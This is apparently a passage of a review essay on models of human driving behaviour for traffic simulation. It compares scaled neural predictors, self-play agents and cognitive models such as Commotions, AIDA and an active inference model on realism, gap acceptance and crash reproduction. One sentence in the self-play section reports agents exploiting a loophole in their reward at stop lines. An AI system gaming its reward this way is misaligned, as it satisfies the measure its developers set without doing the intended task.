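SMART-R1 was first on the leaderboard when its developers submitted it in 2025. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a slightly higher score without reinforcement learning. *DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains agents against a second network trained to distinguish them from human drivers, also reports the best realism among the systems it compares. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open (*Challenges*). The last two rows come from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), whose agent, CNeVA, gives up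 some realism so that a tester can adjust how it drives. Most of the top agents lack such controls.

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) evaluated SUMO, a widely used simulator that runs on hand-written driving rules, which scored 0.653 on the slightly different 2024 version of the metric. SUMO needs far less computing than data-driven simulators, but its drivers behave much less like the recorded ones. This result counts against simple rules but not against cognitive models, which SUMO does not contain.

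Cornelisse, who also co-wrote the survey by Rahmani and colleagues, gives several reasons to distrust small differences in the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On scenes selected to contain no collisions, 32 copies of the real recording scored 0.820 and a random driver scored 0.454, so the leading models are already near the top of the usable range. She also took 5,000 unselected scenes and kept every recorded path but deleted all collisions and departures from the road. The resulting faultless human driving scored only 0.72.

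The cause is a flaw in the data that also affects the argument that recordings already contain human errors. In Cornelisse's sample, 4.2% of recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the dataset shows ordinary driving, she concludes that nearly all the collisions are labelling errors, such as a box drawn too large around a parked car. Collisions and departures from the road make up half the score, and an agent that matches them closely has mostly learned the faults in the labels.

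The score also ignores timing. Two drivers who brake equally hard for two seconds get the same acceleration score even if one starts a second late, although their distances to the car ahead will differ. And 32 futures are too few to measure rare events well. An error that people make once in 10,000 encounters would appear in about 0.3% of sets of 32, so an agent that never made it would score almost the same as one that made it as often as people do.

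### What more data and computing achieve

If recordings contain what a model needs, it should keep improving as the network and the set of recordings grow. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested this at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). They trained 84 token-based networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 s of motion for eight road users from the previous 5 s.

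The team fixed seven computing budgets and looked for the best network at each. A small network can see many examples for a given budget, and a large one can see few, so the best size lies somewhere between. With $C$ for computing, $N$ for parameters and $D$ for training examples, the best choices followed

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.44}$$

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The study's main finding is that the best model size grows roughly 1.5 times as fast as the data, a figure that comes from the ratio of the exponents. Because the exponents are uncertain, the true ratio could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 1.9.

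With the same training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because so much driving is uneventful. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected an 8,000-hour NVIDIA dataset. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the driving, turning 5.2% and lane changing 3%, so doubling such a dataset would mostly add more lane keeping.

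The prediction loss at Waymo fell smoothly as computing grew, but a curve with a floor fitted better than one that kept falling towards zero:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the floor. It may reflect how unpredictable people are, or only the limited dataset and the limited inputs. The networks received positions, speeds, road layout and traffic lights. They could learn how often drivers fail to respond, but with no view of drivers' eyes they could only guess from a car's movement which driver was about to.

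Baniodeh and colleagues then gave the networks a route and let them drive in simulation for 30 s at a time. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. The Bosch study found that displacement error was a poor guide to driving scores, but it compared planners of different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design. Lower loss can mean better driving within a design and still be a poor guide to which design is best. They also caution that they tested too small a range of training compute to establish a law for driving performance.

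The human standard in these tests was Waymo's own professional safety drivers. Ordinary motorists appear in the data as the surrounding traffic. Networks trained on that traffic, but never on the safety drivers' paths, still predicted those paths reasonably well. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as two to three miles of the safety drivers' own driving.

A driving network's average loss can fall without the network handling danger better. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to test whether the future positions of nearby cars could be read from it. With more data, the networks drove better and learned to ignore distant vehicles. In near-collisions, however, information about the vehicle that mattered appeared too late. When the team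 corrected these internal predictions, the networks' plans became safer.

These networks react late, as human drivers do, but for a different reason. A distracted driver does not see the other car, whereas the networks received its position as an input. A simulated agent could therefore crash at a realistic rate for reasons that don't apply to people, and its crash rate would then not change as theirs would if the car had a new touchscreen. Adding rare scenarios to the training data may help, since earlier work that Jeon and colleagues review found that this improves driving more than adding random ones.

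### Agents that learn from each other

Recordings show very little of what happens after a driver makes a mistake. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives this as a reason to replace imitation with self-play, in which an agent learns by trial and error in traffic made up of copies of itself. In the best-known example, GIGAFLOW, agents drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

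Agents trained by self-play without human data drive competently but develop their own habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding. They also disregarded stop signs, exploited a loophole in their reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. This reliance works in training because copies of an agent share its habits. More training alone does not fix the problem. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, planners trained for 100 billion steps still performed differently among IDM cars than among copies of themselves.

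A little human data helps a great deal. The agents in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* earn +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Their training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\tau$ is a network that imitates 30 minutes of human driving, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent must resemble it. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent learned from some 60 years of simulated driving and no human data at all.

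| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average time to finish a scene | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Error along the direction of travel | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Error to the side | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |

The pure self-play agent took roughly the human route but drove much too fast. The paper uses Simon's explanation that people satisfice, aiming to arrive on time, while the agent gets there as quickly as it can. Adding more human data did not raise the realism score further, and the tests used replayed recordings and IDM cars instead of live drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large token-based imitation model as its guide to human driving and reports realism competitive with the best imitation agents.

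These experiments are evidence that competent driving needs very few recordings. They do not suggest that scale will produce human error, because nothing in self-play makes an agent look away or misjudge a gap. If anything, they favour the bounded-rationality argument, because an agent with goals and hardly any human limits drove unlike people until its developers added human data. Similarly, the pedestrians in the Leeds model darted across the road until the modellers limited their movement.

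### The bitter lesson

The general argument for scale comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found that building in researchers' knowledge of the problem helped at first in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Progress then stalled, and methods that relied on search and learning overtook this approach as computing became cheaper. For driver models, this would mean that looming thresholds and glance rules are useful for now but larger networks will outperform them.

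Sutton's examples concern doing a task well, while a driver model has to do it as people do. This difference doesn't defeat his argument, because predicting people is also a task, and Maia shows that learning can outperform other methods at it. The supply of data is the more serious difficulty. A Go program can generate unlimited games, and the rules determine who won each one. Cheaper computing also allows more simulated driving, but it doesn't add records of how real people behaved in the second before a crash.

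### Centaur

The argument has also been tested in psychology. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, including studies of gambling, memory, learning and planning. The transcripts contained more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialist cognitive models did. It also worked on experiments with altered cover stories and on some new tasks.

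Centaur is the most direct evidence that a single network can outperform many hand-built theories on the tasks they were built to explain. Critics accept most of its predictions but dispute what they mean. Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven, and would give reaction times of a millisecond when asked. Outside its training conditions, it did not show human limits. Xie and Zhu found that a model could predict many of the choices well from the participant's earlier choices, with no description of the task, so accurate prediction does not show that Centaur understands what the participant is doing.

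Namazova and colleagues made the criticism of Centaur that matters most for traffic simulation. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from that person's real history, but when the researchers ran it through whole experiments on its own, it behaved differently from people. This is the same gap found between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Developers of traffic agents have methods for narrowing it, such as CAT-K, but they have no such method for the problem revealed by the digit test. Binz and colleagues also had far more examples of every behaviour they wanted to predict than anyone has of crashes.

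### Why cognitive models are hard to scale

Supporters of data-driven models make four practical complaints about cognitive ones, and some are much easier to fix than others.

In an architecture such as ACT-R, a person has to write the rules for merging, roundabouts and every other situation, and can't write rules for situations nobody has imagined. Computational rationality avoids hand-written rules, but someone still has to specify the driver's goals. For example, GIGAFLOW's developers used nine separately tuned reward terms to obtain natural driving. The tedium of writing rules is an engineering problem, and Rahmani and colleagues mention attempts to have language models draft them. The need for someone to foresee what drivers care about is closer to a fundamental problem.

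Cognitive models also tend to handle very few road users. The models of merging and crossing described earlier involve two each, while SMART-R1 simulates up to 128. If each of 32 drivers reasons about every other, the model must compute 992 judgements at each step, compared with two for a pair of drivers. This is an engineering problem, and psychology suggests a solution. Real drivers attend to only a few others at a time, so a model that did the same would need less computation and be more realistic.

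Many cognitive models are slow to fit because they have no formula for the probability of what a driver did. The modeller has to simulate each combination of parameter values many times and compare the results with the data. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 combinations, and simulating each one 1,000 times for 80 steps takes 8 billion steps. Current driving simulators run between 300,000 and 20 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card. If the cognitive model ran that fast, the search would take between seven minutes and seven and a half hours. Slow fitting is therefore partly an engineering problem, but faster computers will not help where several combinations fit the data equally well.

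The objection that the looming equation leaves out road context is the hardest to answer. The equation has no term for a school gate, a bus about to pull out or a light turning amber, all of which change what drivers expect and therefore where they look. A token-based network takes lane lines, traffic lights and all road users' movements as input, and learns which of them matter.

In *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*, Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024) argue that theory-based models can hardly scale to the diversity of real drivers. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to recordings from four American sites. Giving each driver separate parameters worked better than using one set for everyone, but both versions predicted speeds badly. XGBoost, a learned model that combines thousands of small decision trees, also did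 badly and could not predict even its training data.

XGBoost also failed, even though it did not use the IDM's equation. It had almost the same inputs as the IDM (the car's speed, the gap and the speed difference), which suggests that the IDM failed at least as much because of missing information as because of its theory. Errors in the recordings may also have contributed. Much of the advantage of current networks may likewise come from having more information about the scene.

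A cognitive model could receive the same information as a data-driven model, so the limits on its current inputs are a matter of engineering. But it would also need the expectations that drivers use to interpret that information. Drivers learn from years of experience that cars wait at one kind of junction and push through at another, and no theory of perception or attention supplies those expectations. A modeller would have to learn them from recorded driving or list them by hand, and the list would never be complete.

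## Which models predict ordinary and borderline behaviour better?

If cognitive models lack the expectations that drivers learn from experience, they should predict everyday driving worse than networks trained on recordings. Researchers have rarely tested this by having both kinds of model predict the same drivers. The two most direct comparisons date from 2023, one on drivers who pull out in front of another car and the other on drivers who follow the car ahead.

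### Pulling out in front of another car

Markkula and colleagues built their model of two road users to explain why people hesitate and signal to each other. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) adapted it to forecast what a particular driver will do. They call it the Commotions model, after the project that produced it. They compared it with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts paths, and with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a probability from a few measurements.

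The test was gap acceptance, in which a driver without priority either goes before an approaching car or waits for it to pass. One dataset contains the simulated left turns from Zgonnikov and colleagues' study, another contains straight crossings at a simulated junction, and the third contains entries to German roundabouts filmed by drone. Only the roundabout data come from real traffic, although the paper's abstract describes the datasets as naturalistic.

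The Commotions model assumes that two straight paths cross at right angles. To apply it to a roundabout, the team described each car's approach only by its distance from the point where the two paths meet. The model simulates each encounter many times. If the driver goes first in 70 of 100 simulations, the predicted probability of accepting the gap is 0.7. The simulations also predict when the driver reaches the meeting point.

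The cognitive model predicts the probability that a driver goes and the crossing time, but not a path, so the team used Trajectron++ to generate paths. They trained one copy of the network only on drivers who went and another only on drivers who waited. If the cognitive model predicts a 0.7 probability of going, about 70% of its paths come from the copy trained on drivers who went. The predicted crossing time then helps to filter out implausible paths. The team used the same two copies with logistic regression, which doesn't predict a crossing time.

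The team also limited the inputs to what the Commotions model can handle, the movement of two cars at two successive moments. Trajectron++ can use longer histories and other nearby traffic. The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of how each model performs with the same limited information, but it doesn't show which would predict better in a car. Trajectron++ still had one advantage, because it received positions in two dimensions instead of a single distance. When the team tested logistic regression with each kind of input, the two-dimensional version did significantly better in 3 of 8 comparisons on random splits of the left-turn and roundabout data.

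#### Ordinary and unusual decisions

The team randomly split each dataset into training and test data ten times. They also made a "critical" split, which put the least intuitive decisions in the test set, those where drivers accepted the smallest gaps or refused the largest. If most drivers go when they have 6 s and wait when they have 3 s, the critical test set would include the driver who went with 3 s and the one who waited with 8 s. The models would have to predict both after training on more typical drivers.

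Besides displacement error, the team measured how well each model ranked the gaps:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\hat p_{\text{accepted}} > \hat p_{\text{refused}}\big)$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted gap has a higher predicted probability of acceptance, $\hat p$, than a randomly chosen refused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A stricter measure counts how many refused gaps a model can identify without missing a single accepted one, at the last moment when an automated car could still change its plan. Across the datasets and measures, this made 11 comparisons with each rival:

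| Rival and test data | Cognitive model significantly better | No significant difference | Cognitive model significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, random splits | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Trajectron++, critical split | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Logistic regression, random splits | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Logistic regression, critical split | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The cognitive model did best on displacement error in the random splits, where it beat Trajectron++ on all three datasets. On the roundabouts its average error was 1.08 m, against 1.43 m for Trajectron++ and 1.33 m for logistic regression. Logistic regression contains no theory of driving, yet it also had a lower error than Trajectron++, which supplied its paths. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from training separate copies of Trajectron++ for going and waiting. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the cognitive model's predicted crossing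 times explain its lead, and that part of the improvement does count in its favour.

On the critical split, the cognitive model beat logistic regression in 8 of 11 comparisons and never did worse. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that cognitive theory makes a model more reliable in unusual cases. However, the cognitive model never significantly beat Trajectron++ on the critical split, although Trajectron++ also has no cognitive theory. It did significantly worse than Trajectron++ in two of the six comparisons on decisions in the left-turn and roundabout data. Logistic regression is a very simple statistical model, so its weaker results on unusual decisions are poor evidence that learned models in general predict such decisions badly.

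This result counts against the strong form of Rahmani and colleagues' claim that purely data-driven methods cannot replicate what theory offers. It doesn't refute the claim, because accepting an unusually small gap isn't necessarily an error. The driver may have been in a hurry and judged the gap well.

The tie with Trajectron++ may also slightly overstate the cognitive model's accuracy, because the team tried 16 versions of the Commotions model and used results from the same test sets to pick one for displacement error and one for the other measures. Both chosen versions assume that the car with priority keeps its speed, so they simulate only one of the two drivers. Simulating both had helped to explain how people respond to each other, but it did not consistently improve prediction.

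#### Few options and no gradients

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge limits that better data would not remove. One is that the Commotions model works out a future for every combination of behaviours open to the two drivers, which is feasible when each can only go first or second, but not in general traffic. Rahmani and colleagues list a similar restriction for drift-diffusion models, which mostly handle choices between two options.

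The model is also difficult to train. For each simulation, a wrong prediction of who goes first adds 4 points to the penalty, and an error of $t$ seconds in the crossing time adds $t^2$ points, so the wrong decision counts as much as a two-second error. Neural networks are trained using gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter such a score, so thousands of parameters can be adjusted at once. Parts of the Commotions model have no gradient, so the team had to try out settings and compare the scores. Even this became practical only after they made the program roughly 10,000 times faster.

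### Following the car ahead

A cognitive model can be designed to have gradients. *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes one called AIDA (Active Inference Driving Agent). It sorts traffic situations into 20 categories, mainly by distance and closing speed, and estimates which category applies. It predicts how each possible acceleration would change the situation, and plans up to three seconds ahead to reach preferred categories. This structure comes from active inference, but the team fitted the categories, predictions and preferences to recorded driving. AIDA has 7,670 adjustable parameters, more than either of the neural networks in the comparison.

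Both networks learned to imitate the recorded drivers. The simple network has 4,125 parameters and uses only information from the present moment, while the recurrent network has 6,465 and also uses what happened before. The remaining model in the comparison was the IDM, which has six parameters, including one for random variation.

The data came from a 175 m stretch of Chinese highway. The team used 1,254 recordings of one car following another, which averaged 14 s each and totalled about five hours. They trained each model 15 times from different random starting points. They tested the models on other drivers from the same lanes and on 100 recordings from lanes in the opposite direction, where traffic was faster and less dense.

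| Test | AIDA | Simple network | Recurrent network | IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next acceleration, same lanes | Best | Third | Second | Worst |
| Next acceleration, new lanes | Level with the networks | Level with AIDA | Level with AIDA | Worst |
| Position when driving, same lanes | Second | Best | Worst | Third |
| Position when driving, new lanes | Second | Best | Behind AIDA | Behind AIDA |
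| Collisions, same lanes | Varied widely between training runs | More than the IDM | Varied widely between training runs | None |
| Collisions, new lanes | None | None | None | None |

The two rows on acceleration report open-loop tests. In the closed-loop tests, the model drove behind a replay of the lead car. Replay is less of a problem here than at a junction, because the car in front seldom reacts to the one behind.

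AIDA's advantage in the open-loop test disappeared once the models had to drive, and the simplest network performed best. All the differences were fairly small. In the same lanes, typical position errors ranged from 1.8 m for the best model to 2.8 m for the worst, which is little more than half a car length.

The IDM was the only model whose position error rose in the new lanes. Wei and colleagues think this happened because its rule could not adapt to the different speed and density. For example, a desired speed fitted to dense traffic would be too low for a clearer road. The other three models did not take the car's own speed as an input, so their predictions could not depend on it in the same way.

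Only the collision count covers every recording. For the error figures, Wei and colleagues ranked the recordings by error and averaged the middle half, so that a few extreme cases would not dominate. This gives a steadier ranking of the models, but it leaves out the worst quarter of each model's driving, which matters most for safety because serious mistakes would appear there.

The IDM did best on collisions in the same lanes, although the paper concludes that AIDA beat it "on all metrics". Having no collisions was also realistic, since the recorded drivers had none. The best training runs of AIDA and both networks had collisions in at most 1% of recordings, but some runs of AIDA and the recurrent network did much worse.

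In one crash that the team examined step by step, AIDA correctly started to brake, but the gap then closed faster than in any of its training data. None of its 20 categories fitted such an urgent situation, so its beliefs stopped changing and its choice of braking became less definite. The team then replaced AIDA's learned predictions with a simple physical rule that the lead car keeps its speed. This removed all the crashes in these tests but increased the number of recordings with large position errors.

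AIDA's cognitive structure let the team see which part had failed in the crash and repair it, but it did not prevent the failure. People brake harder as looming increases, even if they have never been in a similar emergency, whereas AIDA had to learn that response from data without emergencies. A model based on a theory of human cognition can still fail outside its training data for the same reason as a neural network.

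The simple network's success also depended on how easy its task was. It controlled only speed, while a separate program kept the car in its lane. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes an imitation network that also had to steer. That network predicted final positions accurately, but it collided and left the road extremely often when it drove in simulation.

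### Testing behaviour instead of distance

An alternative to displacement error is to choose a pattern in human driving, measure it in the recordings, and check whether a model's predictions contain it. Srinivasan and colleagues did this for highway merging. Their main variable is the merging car's lead over the car already on the highway:

$$T = \frac{d_h}{v_h} - \frac{d_m}{v_m}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the merging point, $v$ is the speed, and $h$ and $m$ stand for the highway car and the merging car. If the merging car is 60 m away at 20 m/s and the highway car is 125 m away at 25 m/s, the lead is 5 − 3 = 2 s, and the merging car will almost certainly go first.

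All three learned models match the data on who goes first almost perfectly (an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect), even though one of them predicts each car using no information about the others. A model can therefore pass this test without representing any interaction, by continuing each car's motion.

Courtesy lane changes are a better test because the highway driver has to respond to someone else's needs. All three models missed the human pattern for these on US101. Srinivasan and colleagues counted two cars as in conflict if they would arrive within a second of each other. On the more congested I80, one model came closest to the human rate of lane changes in such conflicts for predictions up to four seconds ahead, but it also had the largest displacement errors over the first three seconds. Its error at one second was 1.16 m, about twice that of either of the other two models.

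The test may underrate the models because it used only each model's most likely path. Suppose highway drivers move over in 30% of conflicts, and a model correctly gives moving over a 30% probability every time. Staying in lane is always more likely, so the test would record no courtesy lane changes. A fairer test would sample paths according to their probabilities, as current traffic simulators do.

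The team also counted how often a predicted car came within 0.3 m of another vehicle. This was rare, but all three models, including one that explicitly checks for collisions, did it more often than people. The other cars followed their recorded paths and could not make room, which probably explains part of the difference.

Srinivasan and colleagues found evidence against relying on displacement error, but they did not test a cognitive model, so their results do not indicate whether one would have done better.

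Behavioural measures can also mislead. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted several simulated drivers to recordings from German motorways. They then compared each simulated driver's speeds, accelerations, gaps and speed differences with those of people, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower values mean a closer match.

| Simulated driver | Average mismatch with people | Crashed | Left the road |
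|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Network that outputs several possible actions | 0.10 | 49% | 41% |
| Network that weighs recent history and nearby cars | 0.15 | 45% | 5% |
| IDM with a lane-changing rule | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |

By this measure, a driver who accelerates and steers at random is more humanlike than the IDM, probably because the measure treats each quantity separately. A model can have the right mix of speeds and of gaps, yet combine high speeds with short gaps in a way that people avoid. A useful behavioural test has to examine how one quantity depends on another, as Srinivasan and colleagues did with the merging lead.

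The networks in this comparison are small, so their crash rates don't predict those of the large simulated agents developers now use. Jiang and colleagues also did not test a cognitive model.

### Newer predictors

Later networks also rank differently on paths and decisions. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, built a platform that trains and tests predictors under identical conditions. They applied four networks to the German roundabout data, including the decision to enter or wait:

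| Network | Displacement error | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 0.974 | 0.50 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 0.986 | 0.42 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 0.990 | 0.42 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 0.990 | 0.26 |

Wayformer predicted paths best and decisions worst, while FJMP had the largest path error and the best results on decisions. The *STEP* team suggests that FJMP benefits from predicting all road users together. (These errors use six sampled paths and cannot be compared with the 1.08 m of the Commotions model.)

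The calibration error matters most for simulation. It measures how far predicted probabilities are from the rates at which drivers accept gaps. If a model gives a group of gaps a 90% chance of acceptance and drivers accept 40% of them, the error for that group is 0.5. A model can therefore rank the gaps almost perfectly, with an AUC near 1, and still simulate far too many drivers entering the roundabout.

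The same four networks also made larger path errors, between 3.1 m and 5.8 m, when the team trained them only on Argoverse 2, a mostly American dataset, and tested them on the German roundabouts. Their AUC stayed between 0.966 and 0.984, so they could still largely predict which gaps drivers would take, although displacement error alone would suggest that they had failed.

Small differences between networks' results are weak evidence that one is better. When Schumann and colleagues split the Argoverse 2 data into training and test sets in nine ways, the results for some networks varied so much that FJMP could rank above or below Wayformer. Many published rankings are based on a single split.

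None of these four networks is a cognitive model, and no published study appears to have compared a cognitive model with a current predictor in ordinary traffic. The closest is a small test in the research behind ReD, in which Schumann and colleagues ran ADAPT in a scenario where an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. They report that ADAPT did not capture human behaviour well, and suggest that its training objective was too simple and its training data contained too few emergencies. But they had tuned their own active inference model by hand to human responses in that scenario, which gave it an advantage. The test also involved an emergency, and in the same paper they describe learned models as remarkably and increasingly accurate in routine driving.

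If tested again in ordinary traffic, neural networks would probably predict behaviour better than cognitive models, at least if they could use all their normal inputs. The Commotions model matched Trajectron++ when both received data on two cars at two moments. Networks have since gained far more data, while no cognitive model in these comparisons accounts for more than one other car.

Built-in assumptions may still help where the traffic differs from the training data. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) compared three learned predictors that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They trained each on Argoverse 2 and tested it on Waymo's larger dataset, then did the reverse. The model with the most built-in assumptions generalised best in both directions, even though it was the smallest. All three did poorly after training on the larger dataset,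 which surprised the researchers. These results support building some structure into a model, though not necessarily psychological structure.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) describes a method that could be used to repeat the comparison under harder conditions. It divides existing recordings so that models train on common situations and are tested only on unusual ones, much like the critical split of 2023. Because all the recordings come from the same source, any drop in accuracy comes from the unusual situations and not from a change of camera or format. Before a cognitive model could be tested this way, it would have to handle the bends, lanes and neighbouring cars that the Commotions model leaves out.

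## Can the models reproduce human collisions?

Drivers accept and refuse gaps thousands of times a day at a single junction, but they hardly ever crash there. A model can therefore predict ordinary traffic well even if its simulated drivers crash a hundred times too often, or never. Even if they have the same kinds of crashes as people, at the same rate, the causes might differ. Only a model that reproduces the causes of human crashes can predict how the crash rate will change when one of those causes changes.

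### How many crashes a dataset contains

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, put the human crash rate at about one per million miles. At an average of 25 mph (40 km/h), that is one crash in 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of driving as a full-time job. The same rate gives the number of crashes to expect in the datasets from which modellers learn:

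| Dataset | Distance driven | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes for SMART-R1 (1,230 hours) | 31,000 miles | 0.03 |
| NVIDIA dataset (8,000 hours) | 200,000 miles | 0.2 |
| Waymo scaling study (447,000 hours) | 11 million miles | 11 |
| SHRP 2 | 34.5 million miles | 35 |

*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives the SHRP 2 mileage, and the other distances assume a speed of 25 mph. The table counts only crashes involving the recording car. On these figures, the NVIDIA dataset has an 82% chance of containing none. If ten other cars are in view at any moment, the Waymo data should also contain about 110 crashes involving those cars, though other vehicles will partly hide many of them. Chance alone makes a count of 35 crashes uncertain by about 17%. If a modeller divides those 35 equally among seven types, each count of five is uncertain by about 45%.

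These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a crash. The 100-Car study, an earlier American naturalistic study, covered about two million miles, so at the table's rate it would have had two crashes. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) lists 68 for it. The 100-Car study counted any collision between the car and another object, including bumps that nobody reports. SHRP 2 shows the same discrepancy, since the early portion used in the National Academies report already contained 46 rear-end crashes. A modeller can therefore get more crashes by including minor ones, but a network trained on them may learn little about serious collisions.

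Near-crashes are more common than crashes. The 100-Car data contain 760, or 11 for every crash, and SHRP 2 contains about 7,000. But in a near-crash, by definition, an evasive manoeuvre worked, so the training data for a network that learns from near-crashes include very few drivers who responded too late.

Because collisions are rare, even a very low error rate can also make a model crash far too often. In a simulation with steps of 0.4 s, a driver takes 360 million steps to cover a million miles at 25 mph. A network that makes a crash-causing mistake once in 10 million steps would crash 36 times over that distance, compared with about once for people.

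Researchers who build cognitive models can avoid some of this problem by staging emergencies in a driving simulator instead of waiting for crashes. However, they get only one good observation from each participant, because people who have just had a surprise expect another. In several earlier experiments, participants responded faster or crashed less often after the first emergency.

### A simulated driver in an emergency

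The most thorough cognitive model of collision avoidance is the active inference model behind ReD, by Schumann and colleagues. Four of the seven authors worked at Waymo, which also funded part of the research at Delft. Every 0.2 s, the simulated driver goes through four steps:

1. **Perception.** The driver sees the angle that the car ahead fills and its looming, and works out distance and speed from them. Looming below 0.00215 rad/s goes unnoticed.
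2. **Prediction.** The driver imagines 75 possible futures for the other car over the next six seconds. Equations of vehicle motion, with random changes in steering and acceleration, produce these futures, and the driver favours those in which the other car obeys the rules.
3. **Surprise.** The driver checks how well the current plan would work out in those futures. Bad prospects add to a running total of surprise.
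4. **Planning.** If the total is still below a threshold, the driver continues with the current plan. Once it reaches the threshold, the driver looks for a new one.

An oncoming car could swerve across the line at any moment, and the preference for rule-abiding futures keeps the simulated driver from overreacting to that possibility in ordinary traffic. In an earlier version of the model, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*) gave a future in which the other car entered the driver's lane only 0.02 times the weight of one in which it stayed in its own. If the other car crossed the line in 30 of the 75 imagined futures, those futures would make up 40% of the driver's expectations without this weighting and about 1% with it. When the team simulated two cars passing each other on an ordinary road without the weighting, the driver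 braked or moved aside for no good reason. In the published model, the driver stops relying on the other car to follow the rules after seeing it break one.

The total surprise, $E$, grows as

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

where $\epsilon_t$ measures how much worse the current plan looks than the best possible outcome, added up over the 30 steps of the plan. The constant $\lambda$ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the threshold is 1. A collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s costs 10,000 points for every step of the plan after the impact.

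If every imagined future contains such a collision two seconds ahead, the remaining 20 steps carry a penalty of 200,000 points. The total then rises by about 0.22 per step, and the driver starts a new plan after 1 s. If the collision is three seconds ahead and happens in only half of the futures, the penalty is 75,000 points and the driver takes 2.4 s. Both times assume the danger stays constant and ignore the smaller penalties. Doubt about what the other car will do therefore delays the response.

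To find a new plan, the driver draws 100 candidates at random, keeps the best ten, draws 100 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The limit of 1,000 plans represents how little thinking people can do in an emergency. In one simulation, a car travelling 1.5 s ahead at 15 m/s braked hard. The driver took 0.6 s to notice the braking, 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 s to move a foot between the pedals, so the driver's car began to slow after 1.4 s.

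### Three emergencies

The team first had the car ahead brake to a stop, at four speeds and seven following distances. As in published human data, the simulated driver braked later when the gap was longer, and braked harder when the situation was more urgent. This comparison tests the timing and strength of braking but provides little evidence about collisions, because the simulated driver crashed only when following half a second behind, and the human response-time data did not cover gaps that short.

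The second emergency is a better test. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in Leeds in which 64 people drove at 40 mph for about 13 uneventful minutes. An oncoming car then left its lane about five seconds before the two cars would meet. In the steep version, it crossed the participant's lane and left room to pass on the side nearer the centre of the road. In the shallow version, it stayed near the centre line and left room on the outside. In the medium version, it drove straight down the middle of the participant's lane.

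Nineteen of 21 drivers avoided a collision in the steep incursion and 20 of 21 in the shallow one, but 19 of 22 hit the oncoming car in the medium incursion. Those 19 could have avoided it by steering towards the centre of the road without braking, as the other three did, though only one of the three stayed on the road afterwards. Johnson and colleagues warn against treating the 19 as bad drivers, because nobody could tell in advance whether the oncoming car would return to its lane. If it had, steering towards the centre could have caused the collision.

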